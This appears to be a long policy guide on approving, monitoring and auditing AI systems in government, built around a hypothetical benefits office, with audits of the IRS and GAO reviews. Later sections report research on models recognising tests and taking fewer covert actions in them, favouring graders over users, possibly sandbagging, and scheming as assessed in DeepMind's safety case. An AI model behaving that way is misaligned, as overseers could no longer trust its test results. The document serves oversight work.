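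Another difficulty is that a language model can write a fluent safety case that nobody in the office understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the deciding official should have to show that they understand the case by explaining it, reasoning and predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. For example, the head of the benefits office might have to predict what would happen to claimants if caseworkers' time fell from 12 minutes to eight. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind for a fictional robotics company but have not tried them on real decision-makers.

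None of this helps if approval is certain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, people must refute a defeater, reduce its effect or openly accept it as a remaining risk. If they can do none of these, the case is incomplete and the system should stay out of use. But the people applying the method set the thresholds, so a determined agency could accept every risk. A review body can make refusal more credible by announcing in advance what would lead to it. For the benefits office, it might commit to advising against launch if caseworkers catch fewer than five in six planted omissions.

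### Safety case or checklist

A compliance checklist is the obvious alternative. The figures for time in this table are rough guesses for the benefits office:

| | Checklist | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | One or two days | Two or three weeks for one hazard, plus testing |
| Time to review | A few hours | Several days |
| Skill needed | Knowledge of the rules | Knowledge of the work, the system and how to test both |
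| Good at finding | Missing documents, roles and legal steps | Weak reasoning and evidence that doesn't support the claim |
| Likely to miss | Hazards not on the list, and poor evidence behind a tick | Hazards nobody imagined, and routine duties outside the argument |

If a checklist question was whether a person reviews each decision, the benefits office would truthfully answer "yes", and the review body would miss the four-minute problem. But an excellent safety case about omitted evidence could leave out the fact that the office had sent medical files to its supplier without a privacy assessment, which any decent checklist would catch.

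A checklist saves less work than it seems to. The office has to mark the 3,000 test claims whether it uses a checklist or a safety case, and marking them takes far longer than writing the safety case's argument. A checklist is quicker largely because someone can tick "tested" without doing that work. But for a large and complicated system, the argument alone can take months, and few agencies could spend that long on every use of AI.

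Agencies should use a checklist for every system and write short safety cases only for the hazards that could do the most harm. The benefits office needs one for omitted evidence and another for misread or outdated rules, but not for clumsy wording. A safety case also makes later changes easier because it shows which evidence each claim depends on. If the supplier replaces the model, the office must repeat the test behind claim A. It must also recheck claim B, since the new model's omissions may be harder to notice, but the evidence about the scanner remains valid.

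## Human review, monitoring and audit after approval

Caseworkers at the benefits office caught enough planted omissions to support its safety case, but only after the office gave them 12 minutes for each claim with medical evidence. Rules that require human oversight seldom ask for such a test. They assume that a person who checks the output makes an AI-assisted process safe, and that assumption has four premises:

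1. The system's errors reach the reviewer.
2. The reviewer can recognise an error from the information in front of her.
3. She has enough time to look for it.
4. She has the power to overrule the system, and uses it.

### How many errors remain

The benefits office might make 1,000 serious errors of all kinds a year, including mixed-up records, outdated rules and omitted letters. It sends only some claims for careful review. If those claims contain half of the errors and reviewers catch 80 per cent of that half, they catch 400 errors and 600 remain.

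If a process makes *N* errors, a share *s* of them reaches reviewers, and the reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of those, then *N × (1 − s × c)* errors remain. For example, if there are 1,000 errors and half reach reviewers who correct 80% of those they receive, 600 remain. Perfect reviewers would still leave 500, because half the errors never reach them. If better selection sent 90% of the errors to reviewers who still corrected only 80%, 280 would remain. But selection is difficult, and Yorke found that a model's own confidence score can be a poor guide to which outputs need a second look.

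Reviewers also make mistakes. If they review 25,000 claims and wrongly change 1 per cent of the 24,500 that were correct, they add 245 errors, bringing the total after review to 845. An office that counted only the 400 corrections would credit its reviewers with more than twice the actual net reduction of 155 errors.

How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on how much time she has for each claim, and catching an error is no use if she can't correct it. Australia's aged care assessors might recognise a wrong funding level immediately, but they had no power to change it. A reviewer may also have formal power to correct errors but be discouraged from using it. If a caseworker must write a page of reasons to overrule a "refuse" recommendation but nothing to accept it, while her manager counts claims per hour, she will probably overrule it less often than she should.

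### Experiments on automation bias

People who work with a computer aid tend to give its output more weight than other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. They may overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it, or accept bad advice even when evidence against it is available.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to prompt them, these students responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had the same gauges but no aid. The benefits office's caseworkers are in a similar position when a summary leaves out a letter, because nothing prompts them to look for it.

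Expertise helps reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make their review reliable. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

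A trial with a language model found a smaller effect. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI, so training did not remove the problem. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced it.

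Other studies are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, though this doesn't show that they could spot bad advice.

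Access to independent evidence can't fully explain why the hotline staff did better, because the radiologists could also see the mammogram. The hotline staff were doing their ordinary work with real families, and some of the faulty scores may have looked implausible. The results vary too much for the benefits office to assume its caseworkers would catch errors at the rate found in any one of these studies. The experiments also used far more bad advice than the office's caseworkers see, and caseworkers may become less watchful than people in a laboratory when 99 summaries in 100 are sound.

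### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes faulty systems easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors blame the person who signed off when those systems fail.

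Before an agency could launch an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

One reply is that human review still removes some errors. In the example above, 1,000 errors would remain without review, but only 600 with it, or 845 if the reviewers also introduce mistakes. A caseworker can also telephone a claimant, notice that a letter is ambiguous, or use discretion that the law gives to her but not to the software. These are good reasons to keep people in the process, but they don't answer Green's main objection that agencies rely on human review without testing it.

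Testing human reviewers need not take long. The benefits office learned from only 200 planted omissions that its four-minute check was inadequate. Approving each use democratically would take much longer, and a country with thousands of uses could do it only for the most dangerous ones. Until an agency has tested its reviewers, a review body should assume that they catch few errors and ask whether the system would be acceptable even then.

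### What appeals add

An appeal can correct only the errors that people dispute, but it involves a claimant who has a strong reason to look for them. She knows her own medical history, can supply a missing letter, and may get a decision from somebody who never saw the summary.

Suppose that 450 of the 600 errors that remain after review cost claimants money and the other 150 overpay them. Nobody will probably appeal against an overpayment. Perhaps one in five of the 450 claimants who lost money appeals, and four in five of those appeals succeed, which corrects 72 errors and leaves 528. An office that judged its system by successful appeals would count 72 errors in 100,000 claims, about an eighth of the true number.

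Claimants are less likely to appeal some wrong refusals than others. A claimant whose refusal letter cites "insufficient medical evidence" can't tell that the scanner dropped her consultant's letter. People who are very ill, or who have no adviser, are also less likely to appeal. If the summariser makes most of its errors on disabled people's files, and disabled people appeal less often, the appeal figures will understate how much it harms them. The figures can also make an unchanged system look worse, because clearer refusal letters lead to more appeals.

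The office can estimate the number of hidden errors by choosing closed decisions at random and having a caseworker decide them again from the original papers, without seeing the summary or the first decision. In 1,000 decisions, the caseworker would find about six errors, which would suggest a true number between 220 and 1,300 a year. The office would learn more about the errors that hurt claimants by sampling refusals. If all 450 harmful errors are among 20,000 refusals, a sample of 1,000 refusals would contain about 22.

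After a successful appeal, the office should also search for similar cases, as should have happened after the tribunal rulings against Robodebt. If a tribunal finds that the model applied a repealed rule to one claimant, the office needs to find everyone else whose claim it decided under that rule. It can do this only if it has recorded which version of the instructions produced each summary.

### Changes that end an approval

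A review body approves a particular system for a particular use. Five kinds of change can make the evidence behind that approval out of date:

| Change | Example at the benefits office | What the office must check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model in June | Omission rate, and whether caseworkers notice the new model's omissions |
| Prompt (the written instructions) | Policy staff add a rule about carers | Recommendations on claims the rule affects, and a sample of the rest |
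| Data source | Claimants start sending photographs from their phones | Scanning, omission rate and privacy |
| User group | Temporary staff replace experienced caseworkers | How many planted omissions they notice |
| Purpose | Managers use the summaries to choose people for fraud checks | The whole assessment, starting with the legal basis |

A change of purpose is easy to miss because the software stays the same. A summary good enough to help a caseworker find documents may be an unfair basis for suspecting someone of fraud, and the law that lets the office read medical letters for the first purpose may not allow it for the second.

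Suppliers can introduce changes that nobody in the agency requested. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance and the supplier included a chatbot that the agency had not required. An agency in that position has no performance target to test the new feature against. Data can also change without any action by the supplier. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) expected a model that assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images to become less accurate in regions unlike those it had learned from.

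A full review for every corrected spelling in a prompt would be wasteful. For small changes, the office could rerun a fixed set of test claims and keep the approval if the results stay within a limit it set in advance. But it should compare each version with the one the review body approved, not with the previous version. If ten successive updates each raised the omission rate by 0.05 percentage points, each could pass as trivial, but together they would increase the number of faulty summaries from 800 to 1,300 a year.

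The office also needs a way to keep working while it tests an update. The simplest is a contract that keeps the old version available until the new one passes.

### What to monitor

Monitoring requires a record of how the system behaved when it was working properly. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, makes this record a separate step in a proposal for continuous assurance of AI in the British public sector. The proposal, a concept paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides the work into four "pillars":

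1. Before deployment, the department carries out the usual questionnaires, impact assessments and tests.
2. At activation, it records the incoming data and the system's first results, sets alert thresholds, and formally hands the system from the project team to the team that will run it.
3. In operation, staff compare live results with that baseline and take problems to the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the service. They can retrain the model, restrict its use or withdraw it.
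4. After an incident, the department looks for the cause, changes its risk lists and contracts, and shares the lesson with other departments.

Chakraborty compared the scheme with four existing frameworks: the NIST framework, the OECD's AI principles, the EU AI Act and the UK's AI Playbook. All four thoroughly cover the period before deployment, but three contain little about activation as a separate step, and none provides a way for public bodies to share lessons with one another.

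The case for a baseline is strong. If the benefits office learns in October that the model recommends "refuse" in 14 per cent of claims, it can't tell whether anything is wrong unless it knows that the usual figure was 9 per cent. The evidence for the scheme as a whole is much weaker. Chakraborty was the only person who coded the frameworks, and refined the scheme in about six discussions with officials from two departments, neither of which endorsed it. No department has shown that the scheme reduces errors, and Chakraborty acknowledges that this would need a separate trial.

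At the benefits office, staff would need to watch four things:

- the incoming files, including their length and the share with handwriting or photographs
- the recommendations, broken down by type of benefit and group of claimants
- the caseworkers, including time per claim, how often they open original documents, and how many planted omissions they notice
- the outcomes, including successful appeals by cause and the results of deciding closed claims again

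Fully checking a random sample of claims is the most direct way to measure the fault rate, but also the slowest. If staff check 100 claims a week, they will find an average of 0.8 faulty summaries when the system is working normally, and 1.6 if the fault rate doubles. That difference is too small to detect in a single week. Over 13 weeks, the expected totals are about 10 and 21. An alert set at 17 faulty summaries would detect the doubling about 83 per cent of the time, with a false alarm in about 4 per cent of normal quarters. By the end of those 13 weeks, about 400 faulty summaries would have gone to caseworkers instead of the usual 200. The office therefore also needs faster warning signs, such as a sudden change in the share of refusals, even though these can't show what has gone wrong.

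Poor data can weaken monitoring. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the US tax agency, found that the agency had unreliable data on its chatbots, which limited its ability to tell whether they worked.

### Who can stop the system

The official who runs the service each day should be able to stop the system at once, without calling a meeting. Restarting it should require approval from a more senior official who has seen the cause and the fix. A partial stop is often enough. The benefits office could hide the recommendations and keep the summaries, or send only the handwritten files to caseworkers to read in full. The office should choose the thresholds for each step before launch, when nobody is under pressure to explain away poor results. Outside committees can't be the ones to stop or limit the system, because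 they usually examine an incident after the agency has finished responding.

The power to stop using an AI system also depends on having enough people to do the work by hand. Even with the extra time for medical evidence, the benefits office uses only about 10,000 caseworker hours a year, half of what it would need to read every file properly. If the office dismissed six caseworkers when it introduced the summariser, it could not switch the summariser off without creating a backlog, and its managers would be reluctant to try.

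The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, shows how staff cuts can weaken oversight. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reported that the research unit that runs the agency's AI inventory had lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time. A separate technology team lost half its staff and paused or suspended its support for ten of its 11 AI uses. GAO warned that the IRS could deploy systems without the resources to make sure staff used them responsibly.

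### The audits of the Internal Revenue Service

The IRS uses AI to help decide which tax returns to examine. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, TIGTA (2025) audited the models that two IRS divisions had developed for this and recommended that the IRS use examination results when monitoring and refining them. The IRS can then see when a model repeatedly selects returns that turn out to be correct. But it won't learn much about the dishonest returns a model passes over unless it also examines some of the returns the model didn't select, just as the benefits office can't learn about hidden errors from appeals.

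A second audit, published in September 2026, examined records. According to ExecutiveGov, TIGTA chose five deployed high-impact AI uses that help select work for the IRS and take data from its Compliance Data Warehouse. The IRS had 225 AI uses at the end of 2025, so results from these five can't be generalized to the rest.

| What TIGTA looked for | Result in the five uses |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Two had none; three had one written under older guidance |
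| Records of data-quality tests | One had them; four had none |

IRS staff told the auditors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. Managers agreed that better records would help but had not made standard procedures a priority. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* quotes TIGTA's warning that the lack of written procedures "may result in inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs".

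Vought's memorandum has required the missing impact assessments since April 2026. The IRS promised to complete them by November, seven months late. It should have switched off the two uses without assessments in the meantime, unless they had waivers or pilot certificates. The IRS told TIGTA that, as of July, the Treasury had still not issued guidance on applying the memorandum.

The missing test records show less. The staff may have run good tests without recording them, or run poor ones, and the auditors had no documents to tell them which. The warehouse's internal web page came closest to a warning about the data itself. It advised users not to rely on the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions, but that doesn't show that any figure was wrong.

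Neither news report describes a taxpayer whom the IRS wrongly selected because of these gaps. To establish such harm, an auditor would have to compare the warehouse data for returns the models selected with the source records, then check whether any errors changed the selection. TIGTA found missing records rather than failed tests, so a review body would be wrong to report that "four in five AI uses failed data tests."

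The absence still matters because nobody can repeat an unrecorded check after the data changes, and knowledge of how staff did it is lost when they leave. In July 2026 the IRS put in place a standard process for evaluating data quality. The IRS says its governance policy now also calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and continuing measurement of their performance. Outsiders will have difficulty checking the results because 65 of the 126 active uses that GAO counted in June 2025 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research.

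### GAO's review of AI purchases

For its April 2026 report on acquisitions, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they do not show how common any problem is.

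None of the four agencies required officials to record what they had learned from buying AI. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. The department did not document the lessons, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA officials found that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but did not record the advice they gave the supplier about it. FEMA then kept the supplier for another year, so colleagues elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing about the weakness. Homeland Security said in February 2026 that it had since retired the system.

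Some contracts made monitoring difficult from the start. To meet a deadline, another FEMA team used an existing contract to buy a tool that drafts disaster plans, so it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Officials working on Veterans Affairs' system for assessing benefit claims told GAO they lacked the technical experts to set good criteria for choosing a supplier. The benefits office could easily have both problems.

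For its shared chatbot platform, the General Services Administration runs leading models through the same tests over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. The Pentagon began its Maven project, which looks for possible targets in images, without clear requirements and could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. Maven's managers are adding performance measures to the next contracts.

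GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect and share such lessons, and all four agreed. It found missed opportunities to avoid repeating mistakes, but didn't report how many people, if any, were harmed by repeated mistakes.

### GAO's review of privacy guidance

For its March 2026 report on privacy, GAO brought together 12 experts for three days. They identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when organisations use AI. GAO set aside three that OMB could not reasonably solve through guidance, such as gaps in the law, and compared the other ten with the guidance OMB had given agencies by January 2026. The guidance fully addressed two: building the skills of federal staff, and expanding AI systems with privacy protections in place. It partially addressed the other eight.

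GAO compared documents and did not test agencies' systems for leaks. "Fully addressed" means that the guidance covers every part of the challenge, but agencies may still fail to follow it. A rating of "partially addressed" doesn't mean that an agency has leaked anyone's data.

One of the eight gaps affects the monitoring that high-impact AI needs. The experts pointed out that it is hard to evaluate a model without using sensitive information. OMB lets agencies test a closed model by giving evaluation data to the vendor, but does not explain how to avoid exposing sensitive data during the test. If the benefits office were a US agency, it would have to work out how to protect its 3,000 medical files before sending them to its supplier. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps through new guidance or by helping agencies share what they know. OMB did not comment on the draft.

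## Approving a service built on a frontier model

The benefits office can monitor its own caseworkers, records and appeals, but the model that writes its summaries may belong to a company with which it has no contract. Suppose its supplier rents a frontier model from a large developer and reaches it over the internet. A review body that approves the summariser for one purpose, as most government rules expect, then faces four gaps:

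1. Neither the office nor the supplier can inspect the model.
2. The model can do far more than the office has approval to use it for.
3. The developer can change the model.
4. The model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### A model the office can't inspect or freeze

A developer's staff can study a model's training data, its intermediate versions and the records of how it behaves inside the company, but the office sees only the text the model returns. The supplier is only a customer of the developer and may see no more than the office does, so it might be unable to fulfil a contract that requires it to "explain the model".

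Even specialist evaluators get restricted access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They do not get customer data, legally privileged material or some details of how Anthropic builds its models. A benefits agency is unlikely to get more access than METR.

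The model's abilities beyond the approved task are a separate problem. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what such models can do after training them, and that behaviour depends heavily on the prompts, documents and tools around the model. A model approved for summarising files could also offer a diagnosis or guess from the tone of a letter whether a claimant is lying. If the screen has a free text box, a caseworker with four minutes per claim may type "Does she seem honest?" and get a confident answer, even though nobody has tested the model for that use.

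The office can remove the text box and accept only a fixed form, with a page reference for every statement. That restricts what caseworkers can ask but only partly restricts what the model might write. A summary could still describe a claimant as "exaggerating her symptoms", so the people who check sample summaries should look for judgements as well as omissions.

Using a dated version of the model protects the office from changes only until the developer retires that version. The office then has to test a replacement, and marking the 3,000 test claims takes about 1,500 hours, or 21 weeks for two people working 35 hours a week. If the developer gives 12 weeks' notice, the office needs four markers to finish in time. With fewer, it has to run an untested model or go back to reading files by hand. The contract should set a notice period long enough for the office's existing staff to finish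 the marking.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The best-known early figures come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to the task, the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

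However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than the 0.4 per cent measured in those tests.

Newer models have made the problem harder. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on the model's tests published at its release, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model. Apollo's preliminary tests found no serious misbehaviour, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without much more work. Apollo has continued testing other models, and its *Scheming research* lists its part in the July 2026 system card for OpenAI's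 GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. In September 2026, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* still named evaluation awareness among the main reasons testing a finished model is not enough.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a cautious reviewer can ignore every test that the model might have recognised. If *n* tests find no errors and the model recognised a share *a* of them, only *n × (1 − a)* tests count. For example, if the office finds no summaries containing another person's medical records in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1 per cent. If the model recognised 90 per cent of the tests, only 300 count, and the bound rises to 1 per cent, or 1,000 claimants a year. Nobody knows *a* exactly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

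This adjustment is probably too severe for most of the office's hazards, because the 2025 study measured covert behaviour. A model that misses a sentence in a blurred letter has most likely just misread it, and would make the same mistake in a test. The office could also run the summariser on incoming claims for a month, hide the summaries from caseworkers, and have people mark a random sample. Because these claims are real work, the model would have no difference between tests and real use to detect. A developer worried about a rare and catastrophic act often lacks this option, because it can't wait for the act to happen in order to measure it.

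Apollo and OpenAI have also reported that, as training by trial and reward progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). A summariser with that tendency might write whatever looks complete to a marker, which is another reason for the office's markers to read the whole file before they see the summary.

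### Outside evidence in December 2026

An agency that can't inspect a model can look for evidence from people who have seen more of it.

| Source of evidence | State in December 2026 | Main limit for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' system cards | Published with major new models | The developer chooses most of the tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models with developers' cooperation | Concentrates on security risks |
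| US testing centre | No permanent leader; has stopped publishing its research | Few public findings |
| EU duties on developers of general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | They concern the model, not its use on claims |
| Illinois audits | Due to start in 2028 | No audits yet |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | At Anthropic since October, agreed with OpenAI in November | They mostly study covert behaviour and the developer's controls |

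System cards are the easiest to get. They often include results from outside testers as well as the developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. These subjects are important, but the card doesn't report how often the model leaves a doctor's letter out of a summary, which a benefits agency may need to know.

Government institutes have worked mostly through agreements with developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the British and American institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It reported the assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided which findings to report.

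The American institute was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives US$10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One director was hired in April and lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models.

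CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money. Whether or not the centre is independent, it can't support an approval if it publishes nothing.

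The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August. The framework covers hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News reported in September that the White House had not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The EU AI Act is the most useful legal source for an office that builds or adapts its own system. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation of the model's capabilities and limits to companies and agencies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An office in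 the EU should ask for the documentation before it signs a contract and check whether it mentions long or handwritten files.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months. They can watch a model during training and talk to the people who built it, which an outsider with only the finished model can't do. Signatories of the White House accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but developers still decide most of the terms.

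Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can require METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, to remove material in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

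Anthropic lists independence from the developer as a condition for good evaluation. Its other early choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is harder to reconcile with that condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two companies run a joint business group. A reviewer should give an Accenture report less weight than one from an evaluator with no other business at stake, unless Accenture's includes enough evidence for outsiders to check.

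OpenAI named its assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR assesses alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward.
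- Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks there. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce wants to learn how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI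 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but said the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

The criticism seems fair, though OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable to government readers because a finding of "no sign of sabotage" means little unless they know which records the assessors could search. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access is not enough if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

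Deep access can also produce evidence about the developer as a whole. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside those companies would act against their developers' intentions. Such an assessment provides some evidence of how carefully a company controls its models, but it doesn't test how any of them interprets a benefit claim.

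### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The case claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It rested on two claims:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
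2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, because it did poorly on tests of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They read the safety case separately before discussing it, so that the first opinion would not sway the rest. They then checked its scope and logic, independently identified ways the model could cause harm, weighed the test evidence, and wrote three counter-cases. They followed Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0.

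The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure and published tests, but found that DeepMind had not defined several things the conclusion depended on. DeepMind did not say what counted as "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above US$1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a research team or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

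They also disputed the claim about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated US$2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over US$460 million. In both cases, one bad change passed through ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

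These examples weaken DeepMind's claim but don't refute it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were also accidents by people with no bad intentions to hide, whereas a scheming model would have to get its harmful change past anyone looking for one. But the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary oversight can let through a single change that causes enormous damage, and DeepMind had supported its trust in such oversight with little more than an analogy to human employees.

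The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, which would make it look less capable than it was.

DeepMind gave the reviewers little beyond what it had published. It clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no description of the complete system, including its tools and safeguards, or of the oversight around it. They also had no hazard analysis, no estimate of the remaining risk, and no account of which parts of the argument DeepMind considered weakest. They spent much of their time reconstructing this material, some of which may exist inside the company.

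METR had more information when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Asking the developer can resolve an issue within a day that outsiders might otherwise debate for weeks.

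The DeepMind review found that the published argument was too weak to justify a decision in which a mistake could cause severe harm. It did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Some of the objections, such as departures from the reviewers' preferred notation, matter much less than others. The reviewers said that the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind. The most useful lesson for a government review body is how much the reviewers found from public documents alone, since it can ask any supplier the same early questions about what exactly is being claimed, which system the claim covers, and what decision it is meant to support.

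### Whether a safety result transfers

A developer's result supports the benefits office's approval only if three premises hold:

1. The version the developer tested is the version the office uses.
2. The configuration is the same in every respect that could affect the result.
3. The hazard is the same.

The model version is the easiest to check if the supplier names it. A product name may not be enough, because a developer can release several versions under one name, and a supplier may send simple files to a smaller, cheaper model.

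The configuration includes the written instructions, the length and quality of the files, any filters, and how long the model may reason before it answers. A developer may publish scores from the setting that allows the most reasoning, but a supplier may choose the one that allows the least because it pays for every word of reasoning. Results on clean five-page documents don't reliably predict results on scanned 80-page files.

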